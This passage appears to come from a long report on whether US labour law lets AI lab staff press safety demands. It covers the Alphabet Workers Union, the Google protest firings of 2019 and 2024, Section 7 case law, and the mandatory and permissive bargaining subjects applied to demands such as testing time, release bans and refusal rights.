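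The union credits employee pressure for the voluntary redundancy offer, and Pichai did say that the company had listened to employees. But voluntary redundancy also suits a company that wants to shrink some teams without compulsory layoffs. Google had not granted the three demands that would require it to spend more money or give up more control: guaranteed severance, severance taken as paid leave, and an end to quotas in performance ratings.

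The petition also shows how few supporters become members. It has over four times as many signatures as AWU has members, and the thousands whom Koul hoped to convince have not joined. The job market may be part of the reason. Tan argues that tech workers lost much of their individual bargaining power around 2022, when interest rates rose and layoffs began. On that view, keeping a thousand people paying dues was an achievement.

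Critics have a less generous explanation. Blanc, who is sympathetic to minority unions, has heard that in tech they can become "cliquey pockets of self-selecting leftists". This can happen because a minority union, unlike one that needs a majority, can carry on without winning over colleagues who disagree with its organisers. AWU's statements on ICE and on a ceasefire in Gaza may be popular with its members, but they could put off an engineer who only wants more time for safety tests.

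So far, "an advocacy group with dues" fairly describes AWU's role for Google's engineers on military and safety questions. It publishes statements, gathers signatures and helps people who get into trouble. But for some contract staff it is a full union, with elections and a signed agreement.

Whether the engineers could do more depends on what a strike would do. Tan doubts that one would hurt the company for long, because so many of the engineers build future products that today's profits don't depend on. He points to the New York Times, whose tech staff struck on the day of a presidential election without causing a major breakdown. AI research may be different, since a few months' delay to the next model could matter a great deal to a company racing its competitors. Nobody has tested this, as AWU's list of victories includes no strike by Google's AI engineers.

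## Google's dismissed protesters and the American right to protest together

A company may be able to legally fire AI engineers who protest or stop work over an unsafe release. American law protects some joint protests even where there is no union, but much depends on what the protest is about. Google has fired two groups of staff amid protests over government contracts. Both groups took their cases to the NLRB, and neither appears to have got a ruling on whether the law protected them.

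### The border-agency petition, 2019

In summer 2019 three Google engineers, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman, helped write a petition asking the company to commit not to support US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and related agencies, according to Engadget's *NLRB expands its Google complaint for alleged retaliatory dismissals*. Google fired them that November, along with a fourth engineer, Laurence Berland. It then fired Kathryn Spiers, who had created a pop-up to inform colleagues of their labour rights.

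Fortune (2019) reported that Google accused the four of "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies, which they denied. In a later statement carried by BloombergQuint, Google said they had systematically searched colleagues' work and distributed confidential business and client information. The stated reason matters because an employer may dismiss a protester for breaking a genuine rule, but may not use the rule as a pretext for punishing the protest.

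The NLRB's lawyers disagreed about the case. Its General Counsel decides which charges to prosecute, and the Board's members rule on them separately. KQED's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize* reported that the lawyers issued a complaint in December 2020 over Berland and Spiers but left out the three engineers who had protested over CBP. The lawyers had concluded that labour law did not cover that kind of protest. In May 2021, after Joe Biden became president, the acting General Counsel, Peter Ohr, revived the three engineers' claims.

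The trial opened that August, but no judge resolved the disagreement. Berland had already reached his own settlement, which the NLRB approved in July, according to Fortune (2021). Google settled the rest of the case in March 2022 on undisclosed terms. Style Magazine's *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing* reported that the deal also ended a lawsuit in which three of the engineers accused Google of violating the "Don't be evil" line in its code of conduct.

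The Communications Workers of America, the parent of the Alphabet Workers Union, had brought the NLRB case. According to Vice, it stopped paying for the engineers' own lawyers in March 2021, on the grounds that the agency's lawyers could handle the case. The engineers were disappointed and felt the union had mishandled the case.

### The Project Nimbus sit-ins, 2024

Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. On 16 April 2024, Google staff held sit-ins against the contract at offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. Courthouse News reported that about 20 people in Sunnyvale entered the office of Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, while he was out and hung banners with slogans such as "no AI for military". Police arrested at least nine protesters who refused to end the ten-hour sit-in.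 Google fired at least 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week, National Review reported.

Google said it dismissed the participants because they had disrupted other employees' work, according to Fortune (2024). The company also said that Nimbus was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work.

The protesters wanted more than an end to the Nimbus contract. According to a court's summary of one dismissed employee's claims, reprinted in Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026), they also wanted Google to address the harassment and silencing of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff, and a mental health crisis that they blamed on Nimbus. Both of these demands concern life at work, while the demand to end the contract may not.

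On 29 April the dismissed staff filed a charge with the NLRB. AP's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint* reported that the charge accused Google of unfairly firing about 50 people or placing them on leave. The charge, as quoted by Claims Journal, called the protest "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work". The staff also argued that their working conditions included building software for sale to governments such as Israel's, according to The Washington Post's *Fired Google Workers Who Protested Israel Deal File Complaint With Labor Board* (2024). If the Board accepted that, staff who build a model could make the same argument about how their company releases or sells it.

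By mid-May 2026 the NLRB's *Recent Charges and Petitions Filings* listed the charge as closed, with no reason given. The workers may have settled or withdrawn it, or the agency may have dismissed it.

Some of the protesters have got further under civil rights law, which forbids employers to punish people for opposing discrimination. In September 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a proposed class action to continue. She held that it was too soon to decide whether the staff had lost their protection by protesting inside the office, according to Law360's *Anderson et al v. Google LLC*. A judge in New York let part of a similar suit go ahead in July 2026. These claims depend on the protesters' complaints about discrimination, so a similar claim would not help someone whose only complaint was about an AI model.

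### What Section 7 protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". Another part of the Act, Section 8(a)(1), forbids employers to punish them for it. A dismissed protester has to get past five questions:

1. Does the Act cover this person? It excludes supervisors and managers, which may rule out some senior researchers.
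2. Did employees act together? Two people are enough.
3. Were they trying to improve their position as employees?
4. Did they protest in a way that forfeits protection?
5. Did the employer punish them for the protest, or for something else?

The Board must also have authority over the employer. In February 2026 it gave up oversight of SpaceX and dropped the case of several engineers the company had fired. Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* reported that the law now covering the engineers lacks equivalent protections.

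Staff don't need a union to use Section 7. In *Washington Aluminum* (1962), non-union workers walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act protected them. The Act also protects some public complaints. A construction contractor fired five employees after several of them described hazardous working conditions in a YouTube video. All five received full back pay in a settlement, according to the NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity*.

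*Eastex* (1978) deals with the third question, the purpose of the protest. An employer refused to let employees hand out a newsletter on company property. The newsletter urged colleagues to register to vote and to oppose a state "right-to-work" provision, a type of law that weakens unions by banning compulsory union fees. The Supreme Court held that Section 7 protected the distribution, even though the employer could not grant what the employees wanted. The Court said that Section 7 covers employees' attempts to "improve their lot as employees" through outside channels, but that at some point the connection between the activity and their interests as employees becomes too "attenuated" to count.

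Employees can also speak up for other employees. Amazon fired two technology workers who had publicly supported its warehouse staff, and NLRB lawyers concluded that the agency should prosecute. Amazon settled in 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fired Techies Who Aided Warehouse Workers, NLRB Memo Says* (2021). However, the warehouse staff were workers with their own pay and conditions to protect, unlike the general public.

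A protest with a proper purpose can still lose protection under the fourth question. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), television station technicians in a pay and contract dispute gave out handbills that attacked the quality of the station's programmes but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court allowed the station to fire them for disloyalty. They would have had a much stronger case if they had tied their criticism to the dispute.

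In September 2026 the Board's Republican majority abandoned tests that had allowed workers some leeway for outbursts during otherwise protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

### Speaking up for patients

The most difficult precedent for AI safety campaigners is the NLRB's *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc* (2004), which concerned a nursing home near Buffalo, New York. Part of the building had no central air conditioning, and during a heatwave in July 2002 four patients went to hospital. Others grew lethargic and pulled off their clothes. Carol Gunnersen, a nurse, dialled the state's Patient Care Hotline and passed the phone to Kathleen Reed, a nursing assistant. Reed posed as a patient's relative and reported that residents were dehydrated, that the staff had no water and that she was very hot. The home suspended both women and then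 fired Reed.

The Board ruled against them by three votes to two and dismissed the case. All five members agreed that the women had acted together, but the majority found that they had done so for the residents and not to improve their own working conditions. Both women had said the same at the hearing. The majority commended their conduct.

One of the three, Ronald Meisburg, wrote separately that the Act "is not a general whistleblowers' statute". He compared patients' well-being to a factory's product. The goods workers make are not a condition of employment, he argued, even if the workers care a great deal about them. The same argument could easily be made about an AI model.

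The two dissenters replied that caring for patients was the women's job, so heat that harmed the patients also changed the work. Staff had orders, for example, to "push extra fluids" on residents. The dissenters also argued that the women's reasons for calling were irrelevant if the call was meant to change something that affected their work. They cited the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund, who argues that employees have an interest of their own in how their work affects the world. That reading would protect most AI safety protests, but the Board has not adopted it.

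*Orchard Park* followed several earlier rulings on complaints that affected outsiders:

| Case | What staff did | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
| *Misericordia Hospital* (1979) | Helped prepare a report to an accrediting body on staffing levels and patient numbers | Yes |
| *Lutheran Social Service* (1980) | Criticised planned changes and managers' competence at a home for troubled young people | No |
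| *Parr Lance Ambulance* (1982) | Refused to operate an ambulance without adequate equipment | Yes |
| *Good Samaritan Hospital* (1982) | Criticised the management of a developmental learning programme | No |
| *Autumn Manor* (1983) | Testified about alleged patient abuse at a relicensing hearing | No |

Patients stood to gain in all of these cases, but staff won only the two in which they lacked the colleagues or equipment to do their own jobs properly. In the others, the Board saw the complaint as being about how managers ran the service. The seriousness of the danger made little difference, since a complaint about staffing was protected but testimony about patient abuse was not.

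### Protests with more than one aim

Many tech-worker protests, like the Nimbus sit-ins, combine a cause with a complaint about work. In *Home Depot* (2024), the Board ruled for a worker who had displayed the initials of Black Lives Matter. It held that improving working conditions need only be "an objective" of a protest, even if other aims are more important. The same year, it ruled against staff of a Birmingham bar who had joined Black Lives Matter demonstrations outside work, because they were not trying to change their own terms of employment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers’ BLM Protest Activity Not Shielded by Federal Labor Law* (2024).

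In July 2026 the General Counsel's lawyers applied the test to a dispute much like Google's. Microsoft had fired two employees over an event on its campus that opposed the company's cloud contracts with Israel. The invitation linked to a web page, which linked to a petition from months earlier that included a demand about the safety of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff. The NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026) concluded that this indirect link did not make better working conditions an objective of the event.

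The employees also argued that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its profits and finally their own pay. The lawyers found this link to pay too remote. They added that attempts to set a company's managerial policies or "influence the product" fall outside Section 7. An AI company could use that sentence against almost any protest over a release.

The email is advice to a regional office and does not bind any court or Board member. OnLabor (2026) treats it as a sign of how the General Counsel will approach similar cases. The General Counsel's approach matters a lot in practice because workers cannot take a Section 7 claim to the Board unless the General Counsel agrees to prosecute. The email also says that the General Counsel wants the Board to overturn *Home Depot*. But the agency's lawyers changed their position on the CBP petition within months of a new president taking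 office, and they could do so again.

### A petition about understaffed safety testing

Suppose eight people who test models at a frontier lab petition for more staff. They write that they are working nights, cannot finish their assigned tests and fear they will be blamed if a dangerous flaw gets through. Their complaint resembles the one in *Misericordia*, and Section 7 probably protects the petition even if it also mentions the public.

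A petition that said only that the public deserves more thorough testing would be riskier, because the company could call it a complaint about product quality. The signatories could cite *Parr Lance*, in which a federal appeals court said that health workers keep their protection even if they describe a problem "solely in terms of its effect on patient welfare", provided it relates to a working condition. Nobody knows whether the Board would extend that reasoning from patients to the users of an AI model, and the signatories might not find out until after they had lost their jobs.

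Employees can therefore probably campaign safely for the third of the six sample demands, minimum staff and time for safety tests, if they present it as a workload issue.

### A public warning about a dangerous model

Now suppose five researchers announce publicly that their employer's new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Of the three examples, this one has the weakest claim to protection. *Orchard Park* suggests that its purpose is to protect outsiders, and under *Jefferson Standard* the company could treat it as an attack on its product unconnected to any labour dispute. If the researchers cited internal test results, the company could also say that it fired them for disclosing confidential information, much as Google did in 2019. (A call for customers to boycott the model would raise separate rules.)

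The researchers might answer that a model capable of causing a catastrophe endangers them too. But they would face that danger as members of the public, and the test in *Eastex* concerns their interests as employees.

Workers would do better to object to something the company has done to its staff, such as threatening a colleague who raised the risk internally or imposing a gagging clause. The "Right to Warn" letter of 2024 did roughly this. It described dangers to the public, but its demands were about retaliation and what employees may say, which are much closer to terms of employment. It is unsettled how prominent such a demand must be, though the Microsoft email suggests that a link to it would not be enough.

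Whistleblower statutes, by contrast, can protect a person who acts alone and for the public's sake, but usually only if they make certain kinds of report to certain recipients.

### A one-day stoppage over a release

If sixty engineers with no union stay home the day before a launch to protest weeks of compulsory weekend work, *Washington Aluminum* should protect them. If their only demand is that the company hold back a model that failed its safety tests (the fifth sample demand), they are trying to influence the product, and the present General Counsel would probably decline to prosecute the company.

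A stoppage over both working hours and model safety would test the limits of *Home Depot*. The engineers could say that the rushed schedule was exhausting them and making the model unsafe, so a delay would solve both problems. This seems a stronger case than Microsoft's, because working conditions would be part of the dispute from the start. The company could cite a 2012 appeals court ruling against newspaper staff who wanted more control over what their paper published. The court said that employees cannot gain protection by "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one". The outcome may depend on whether the engineers had complained about their hours before anyone mentioned the model.

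A joint walkout is also different from declining one project while carrying on with the rest of the job. The labour-law scholar Catherine Fisk told KQED that employees have no legal right to refuse certain kinds of work unless they have negotiated a contract that grants it. The second sample demand would create that right.

Finally, the engineers should stay at home or protest outside. According to the NLRB's guidance on strikes, the Act does not protect a sit-down strike, in which employees stay on the premises and refuse to work, even if their complaint is about pay. A short, peaceful gathering at work may still be protected, but ten hours in an executive's office would be much harder to defend. The two Microsoft employees had ignored repeated requests to move their event to public land nearby, which gave the company a reason to fire them that was unrelated to Israel.

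## What American law makes an employer bargain over

A frontier lab that recognises a union has to bargain with it over pay, but probably not over whether to release a model. American judges developed this distinction in disputes about factory maintenance crews, nursing-home cleaners and journalists' free baseball tickets. None of the leading cases concerns AI, so applying them to the six sample demands takes some guesswork.

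### Proposing a clause without insisting on it

The split between mandatory and permissive subjects comes from a dispute over two unusual clauses that an employer wanted. In 1953 the Wooster, Ohio, division of Borg-Warner told the United Auto Workers that it would not sign an agreement without them. One required a secret vote of all employees, including non-members, on the company's last offer before the union could strike. The other recognised only the union's local branch, not the parent union, which the NLRB had certified. The workers went on strike, but the branch gave in and signed after about six weeks.

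In *Borg-Warner*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that both clauses were lawful and would bind the union if it agreed to them. The company could propose them, but it could not refuse to reach an agreement on pay and hours unless the union accepted them. By the same rule, if a promise to hold back unsafe models was a permissive subject, a lab's union could not refuse to sign a pay deal until management made that promise.

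Justice Harlan, who dissented over the strike vote, could not see how anyone could bargain for a clause without being free to insist on it. He expected negotiators to hold back for fear that arguing hard would count as insisting. The line between proposing a clause and insisting on it is awkward in practice. A union can presumably offer to take a smaller pay rise in exchange for a safety clause, but it must be willing in the end to sign without the clause.

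A union is in a much stronger position if the subject is mandatory. The employer must bargain before changing its practice, must give the union the information it needs to understand the problem, and may face a strike if the talks fail.

### Contracting out, and Justice Stewart's limit

In July 1959 Fibreboard, a manufacturer, told the union at its plant in Emeryville, California, that a contractor would take over the maintenance work. The maintenance staff's agreement would expire in four days, and the company said negotiating a new one would be pointless. It hoped to save about $225,000 a year, largely because the contractor would spend less on staff and benefits.

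In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained with the union before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's. The same work continued in the same plant, and the company's reason was labour costs, which unions and employers often settle by negotiation. The Court also upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay. A lab that replaced its in-house model testers with a contractor's staff, doing the same tests under similar conditions, would be in much the same position.

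Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but thought the majority's reasoning could be applied too broadly. In a separate opinion, which two colleagues joined, he pointed out that decisions about product design, sales, advertising and finance can all affect people's jobs. He found it "hardly conceivable" that an employer had to negotiate them with a union. Some decisions, such as investing in labour-saving machinery or closing the business, "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control" even when they put people out of work, he wrote. He also listed "what shall be produced" among the larger questions that the ruling did not address.

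Stewart's opinion did not bind other judges, but they followed it anyway, and it has become the main obstacle to bargaining over an AI model.

### The nursing home that cut its cleaners' fee

First National Maintenance supplied cleaners to businesses in New York. About 35 of its employees worked at Greenpark Care Center, a Brooklyn nursing home. Greenpark reimbursed the company for their wages and paid it a weekly fee, which had fallen from $500 to $250. The company was losing money there, and in July 1977 it said it would leave unless the fee went back up.

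The cleaners had voted for a union that March. On 28 July the company told them they would lose their jobs in three days. A union official phoned to ask for a delay to allow bargaining, and the company refused. The NLRB found the refusal unlawful, and a federal appeals court agreed.

By seven votes to two, the Supreme Court reversed that decision. The U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981) divides management decisions into three classes:

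| Kind of decision | The Court's examples | Must the employer bargain? | A likely equivalent at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects jobs only indirectly | Advertising, product type and design, finance | No | Releasing a model |
| Almost entirely about relations between employer and staff | Order of layoffs, production quotas, work rules | Yes | Setting testers' workloads |
| Ends jobs directly, but for reasons unconnected with the staff | Leaving Greenpark | Over the decision, it depends on a balancing test; over the effects, yes | Closing a safety team |

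For a decision of the last kind, the employer must bargain only if the benefit to labour relations and collective bargaining "outweighs the burden placed on the conduct of the business". The majority thought the benefit at Greenpark would have been small, because the union could not change the fee in dispute, which Greenpark set. Unlike Fibreboard, the company also had no plan to replace the cleaners or move the work elsewhere.

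A lab that closed its safety team because it was giving up that line of research could argue that it was like First National Maintenance. If it instead gave the team's work to a contractor, the union could cite *Fibreboard*. The Court expressly left open how the test applies to other decisions, including automation, which might matter a good deal to AI researchers whose employer is trying to automate their work.

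The company did have to bargain over the effects of leaving, and by the time of the ruling it had agreed with the union on severance pay. Employers must hold such talks "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time". By analogy, a lab that took on a Pentagon contract would probably have to bargain over any longer hours or transfers the contract caused, though it could sign the contract first.

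### Why the Court drew the line there

The majority believed Congress never meant unions to be equal partners in running the business. An employer may need to act fast or in secret, and a duty to bargain would let a union delay a decision it could not realistically improve. Employers also need to know in advance whether the duty applies, because a wrong guess could cost them a lot in back pay. The justices noted that few existing agreements gave unions a say over the scope of a business, and that clauses on advance notice or the effects of a decision were more common.

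A lab could make nearly all of these arguments about a launch. It would say that a competitor might release first, that details of the model might leak, and that a union opposed to the launch would drag out the talks.

Justice William Brennan, in dissent, accused the majority of speculating and of considering only management's interests. He cited negotiations in which the United Auto Workers made concessions that helped keep Chrysler in business. He wrote that not every closure is rushed or secret, and he saw little reason why discussing the decision itself would add much delay, since the employer must bargain over a closure's effects anyway. Scribner (1982), in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB*, noted that the ruling also overturned the NLRB's long-standing policy of requiring employers to bargain over partial closures.

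Critics also object more broadly that the limit removes the decisions that matter most to staff from bargaining. The majority itself called continued employment a matter of "central and pressing concern" to them. The cleaners could negotiate their severance pay but not the decision that ended their jobs. Similarly, AI staff might negotiate over weekend work before a launch but not over the launch itself.

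This criticism is persuasive about job losses, but it supports bargaining over AI safety less than it first seems to. Brennan argued that people should be able to bargain when their own jobs are at stake, and releasing a model usually threatens nobody's job at the company. A release resembles a decision about product design, which Brennan did not argue employers must bargain over. Even if his view had won, a ban on unsafe releases would probably still be a permissive subject.

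### A newspaper's code of ethics

A dispute at the Pottstown Mercury, a newspaper in suburban Philadelphia, is a closer parallel to AI safety because it concerned the integrity of the product. In April 1974 the paper's publisher, who had Watergate in mind, posted a code of ethics. Staff could no longer accept gifts or free travel, and they had to avoid outside jobs, political activity and community service that might compromise their integrity. Until then they had accepted all sorts of free tickets, some of them handed out by the editor. Anyone who broke the code could be disciplined or even dismissed.

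The Newspaper Guild, the staff's union, asked to bargain over the code. The publisher refused, arguing that ethical standards were part of the newspaper's quality and therefore his to set.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, partly agreed with him in *Newspaper Guild of Greater Philadelphia, Local 10 v. National Labor Relations Board* (1980). The judges adopted Stewart's limit and accepted that editorial integrity "lies at the core of publishing control". They compared a newspaper's credibility to a manufacturer's machinery. But they refused to exempt the whole code from bargaining, and told the NLRB to weigh each rule's importance to the paper against its effect on the staff.

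The judges distinguished a gift meant to buy favourable coverage from a baseball ticket that half the town's journalists receive. They saw a clear conflict of interest in doing public relations work for a major advertiser, but usually not in helping a community organisation. They added that reporters may need rules that maintenance staff don't. They also rejected the NLRB's earlier compromise, which let the publisher write the rules alone but made it bargain over the penalties, because a penalty means nothing without the rule it enforces.

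The National Labor Relations Board's *Peerless Publications, Inc. (Pottstown Mercury)* (1987) set out a test for whether an employer must bargain over a workplace rule. If the employer can punish staff for breaking the rule, the Board presumes that the employer must bargain over it. To rebut this presumption, the employer must show that the rule protects the "core purposes of the enterprise", is narrow and clear, and covers only the staff it needs to cover.

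The Mercury's code failed because it applied to everyone, covered their private lives and contradicted itself. One provision required staff to correct errors promptly, while another allowed "no excuse for inaccuracies", so admitting a mistake could get a reporter dismissed. Thirteen years after the code appeared, the Board ordered the publisher to withdraw it, but left him free to write a narrower one.

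At the Mercury, management wanted the ethical rules and the union objected. At a frontier lab the staff would be asking for the rules, but the same reasoning applies. A lab probably would not have to bargain over a rule that forbids its model testers to take money from competitors. If a union wanted a say in when a model is safe enough to release, the lab could reply that safety is as central to its business as credibility is to a newspaper. A company whose mission is centered on safety would therefore have a stronger argument for deciding alone.

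The parallel is weaker in one respect, because newspapers have special constitutional protection. In *Ampersand Publishing, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (2012), the D.C. Circuit ruled against protesting staff at the Santa Barbara News-Press, relying heavily on the First Amendment's protection of the press. It held that a publisher has absolute authority over what the paper prints. A lab may not be able to claim similar protection for its decision to release a model. But the court added that ordinary labour law also leaves the quality of a product to management, and a lab could certainly cite that.

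### The staff's own safety

Employers must bargain over the physical safety of their own staff. In his *Fibreboard* opinion, Stewart named "what safety practices are observed" as an obvious condition of anyone's employment, along with hours and the amount of work. When Congress revised the National Labor Relations Act in 1947, the House of Representatives wanted to limit bargaining to a fixed list of subjects. Even that list included health and safety at work. Congress rejected the list in favour of the broader phrase "terms and conditions of employment".

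If a lab employs biologists to check what information its models can provide about dangerous pathogens, it must therefore bargain over the biologists' protective equipment. It probably does not have to bargain over whether the public gets access to the models, even though the danger comes from the same pathogens.

### Soviet timber and the Pentagon

A demand about customers may be unlawful rather than merely permissive. The Act bans clauses that make an employer stop doing business with someone else, known as "hot cargo" agreements after the unions' name for goods from a firm they were boycotting. It also bans strikes for the same purpose, as part of its ban on secondary boycotts, which mainly protects businesses that have no part in the union's dispute.

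The leading case on political boycotts began on 9 January 1980, when the head of the International Longshoremen's Association told its members to stop handling Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. Allied International, an American importer, was shipping timber from Leningrad on an American line, and an American company in Boston employed the dockers who would have unloaded it. The union had no complaint against any of the three companies, but the boycott forced Allied to renegotiate its Russian contracts and buy much less.

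In *Longshoremen v. Allied International* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that this was an illegal secondary boycott. The justices called the union's aims understandable and "even commendable", but refused to make an exception for political protests, partly because judges would struggle to tell political aims from labour ones. They also rejected a free-speech defence. Allied could sue the union for damages, and Townsend reported in *US dockers liable in Soviet boycott* that the sums at stake were large.

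The same boycott held up a fertiliser ingredient at the port of Jacksonville, Florida, where the dockers' agreement contained a no-strike clause. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals, Inc. v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal court could not order the dockers back to work while an arbitrator was deciding whether they had broken the clause. If the arbitrator ruled against them, the employer could get a court order and claim damages. A political strike at an AI lab might therefore last for a while but still cost the union a lot of money.

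It is unclear how closely a strike over a lab's military contract would resemble the dockers' boycott. The dockers hurt companies that had nothing to do with Afghanistan, whereas a lab that sells to the Pentagon has chosen that customer. Its staff could argue that their dispute is with their own employer, over their own work. The company would answer that the Act forbids a union to force "any person" to stop doing business with another, and that the Supreme Court has already refused to add an unwritten exception to those words. The company seems to have the stronger argument when the customer is another business.

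It is less clear that the bans apply when the customer is a government. The Act excludes the federal government from its definition of an employer, but both bans refer to doing business with any other "person", and the definition of "person" doesn't mention governments. The dockers' case doesn't resolve this, because although their target was a foreign state, the dealings they interrupted were between private companies. If a lab sold its model through a defence contractor such as Palantir, the customer would be a private company and this doubt would not arise.

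A union is unlikely to win much sympathy from the courts by arguing that its dispute concerns war. The State Department had said the dockers' boycott conflicted with American foreign policy, and the justices cited that as a further reason to apply federal labour law.

### The six demands

Protection for critics, the first demand, is a mandatory subject of bargaining where it limits discipline or dismissal. Stewart treated limits on an employer's power to dismiss people as an established subject of bargaining. A gagging clause would come under the *Peerless* presumption if staff could lose their jobs for breaking it. Similar office rules at the Mercury made unpublished material confidential and required staff to avoid conduct outside working hours that might cause "loss of business or patronage". The NLRB ordered the publisher to withdraw these rules along with the rest.

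A lab might still be able to impose a narrow rule to protect trade secrets. A union could bargain over the agreements current staff have to sign, even those that bind them for life. Releasing former employees from such agreements is probably a permissive subject, since mandatory subjects concern the employer's relationship with its employees.

The right of refusal is also a mandatory subject of bargaining, or very close to one, because it concerns who does which work and what happens to someone who refuses, and unions already bargain over both. The lab would probably object that enough refusals could stop a project altogether. A union could address this by letting the company assign the work to somebody else.

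The third demand, for test staffing and time, probably has to be split. Workload is a condition of employment, so a minimum number of testers is likely to be mandatory if the union can show that the present team is overloaded. It would be harder to show that a minimum testing period is mandatory. The union could argue that deadlines determine people's hours, and the company could argue that the union is telling it when to launch its product. The company would probably win if the testing period has no connection with anyone's workload.

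The fourth demand, an independent oversight body, looks like a permissive subject of bargaining because it would give staff a share in governing the company. The majority in *First National Maintenance* thought Congress never intended to require that. Adding seats for staff would make the body more representative, but it would not turn the body's decisions into working conditions.

The ban on releasing a model that fails its safety tests is the clearest permissive subject of the six. Deciding whether to release a product is part of deciding what to produce, and it usually affects jobs only indirectly.

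The last demand combines two bans that the law may treat differently. A promise not to sell to a named military customer is at best a permissive subject of bargaining, and it may be void as a hot-cargo clause. A promise not to supply models for use in weapons looks less like a boycott, because it restricts what the company makes rather than whom it deals with. It is still permissive, and a company that wanted to get out of it might argue that it is in effect a ban on certain customers.

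### Changing the wording

A union can often bring a permissive demand closer to the mandatory category by describing what an employee may be made to do. "Do not release a model that fails its tests" is about the product. "No one may be ordered to sign off an untested model" is about an instruction from a manager and the punishment for disobeying it. Other demands can change in the same way, but each loses something:

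| Original demand | Reworded as a working condition | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum testing period | No tester has to complete more than a set number of tests a week | Release with some tests unfinished |
| An independent oversight body | A joint committee hears appeals from staff punished for safety objections | Ignore the committee's views on the model |
| No release of a model that fails its tests | No one may be ordered to sign off an untested model | Find a willing signatory, or drop the signature |
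| No sales to a named military customer | No one has to work on that customer's projects without consent | Make the sale and use other staff |

The effect of the sign-off clause would depend on how the lab approves its models. If the lab's procedures required a signature from the testing team, a refusal could hold up the launch. If a vice president could sign instead, the clause would protect the testers' consciences and jobs but might not delay the launch at all. The clause also covers only untested models. For a model that was tested and failed, the testers would need a separate clause, such as a right not to certify that it passed.

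New wording won't help much if it's obvious that the staff care only about the product. In the Santa Barbara case, the newsroom's demands included a contract on pay and hours. But when asked under oath what else the staff had wanted from a contract, a reporter said they had been focused on protecting themselves from ethical breaches. The D.C. Circuit used her answer as evidence that control of the newspaper was the real issue. That case was about the right to protest, but the NLRB might also consider the purpose of a bargaining demand, not just its wording. The clause on signing off would be far more convincing if managers had pressed testers to approve something they hadn't checked.

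A union could also use the employer's duty to bargain over the effects of its decisions. It might accept that the company alone decides when to release, then negotiate for advance notice of each launch, limits on overtime and a right to move off the project. Advance notice might help safety most, since staff who learn of a launch a month ahead have time to raise objections.

### What a willing employer could agree to

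Whether a subject is mandatory or permissive matters less if the employer wants an agreement. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *First National Maintenance* that the two sides can put any lawful permissive term into an enforceable contract. A lab could therefore promise to set up an oversight body, wait 30 days before each release or hold back any model that failed its tests. If the lab broke its promise, the union could take the dispute to arbitration under the usual grievance procedure.

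A labour arbitrator is unlikely to know whether a model is dangerous, so a clause that banned "unsafe" releases would likely lead to an argument between experts. A clause that specified the tests, the pass marks and who could change them would be easier to enforce. If it didn't specify who could change them, management could comply by making the tests easier.

Such a clause might also be less durable than one on pay. The duty to bargain before changing existing terms applies only to mandatory subjects, so the company could probably drop the clause without negotiating once the agreement expired. The union could ask for it again but could not lawfully refuse to sign the next agreement without it. A right of refusal would be more secure, because the company would generally have to keep it in place while the two sides bargained over a new agreement.

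An employer and a union may be unable to make a binding agreement to ban sales to a named customer, even if both want one. The ban could count as a hot-cargo clause, an employer's promise to a union not to do business with someone else, and such clauses are void. The company could still adopt the ban as its own policy, but it could then withdraw the ban without asking the union, as Google did with its weapons pledge.

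## Whether AI researchers count as employees who may unionise

An employer's duty to bargain under the National Labor Relations Act covers only employees, a category that excludes supervisors and managers. They have no right to vote for a union, and the company can fire them for joining a protest even when the Act protects the employees who take part. At a frontier lab, it isn't obvious who counts as management, since a junior engineer may run a costly experiment and a tester's report may delay a launch.

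### Professionals and supervisors

The Act expressly covers professional employees, a category that includes most AI researchers.

The US National Labor Relations Act defines a supervisor by a list of 12 powers over "other employees", which include hiring, firing, promoting and assigning them, and "responsibly" directing their work. Someone with any one of these powers can be a supervisor, even if they only make effective recommendations and someone else makes the final decision. But they must act in the employer's interest and use independent judgement, not just follow a routine.

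For years the NLRB held that nurses did not use independent judgement if they relied on ordinary professional skill to direct less-skilled staff. The Supreme Court rejected that view in *Kentucky River* (2001), holding that the test is how much discretion someone has, whether or not it is professional. A lead researcher therefore can't avoid being classed as a supervisor by arguing that their decisions are scientific.

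The NLRB's *Oakwood Healthcare, Inc* (2006) applied this to a Michigan hospital, where "charge nurses" ran the shifts for an extra $1.50 an hour. The Board defined "assign" as giving someone a place, a shift or a significant overall task. Telling a colleague which small job to do first doesn't count. A person directs "responsibly" only if they have authority to correct other people's work and face consequences if those people do it badly.

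The Board found that twelve nurses who always served as charge nurses were supervisors, because they matched their colleagues' skills to patients' needs. Nurses who rotated through the role kept their rights as employees, since the hospital had not proved that they did it regularly and for a substantial part of their time. The Board has treated 10 to 15% of working time as substantial. In two related cases, described by the law firm Littler, it found that charge nurses at a nursing home and "leads" at a factory were not supervisors. At the nursing home, most assignments were requests that staff could turn down.

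### A university run by its professors

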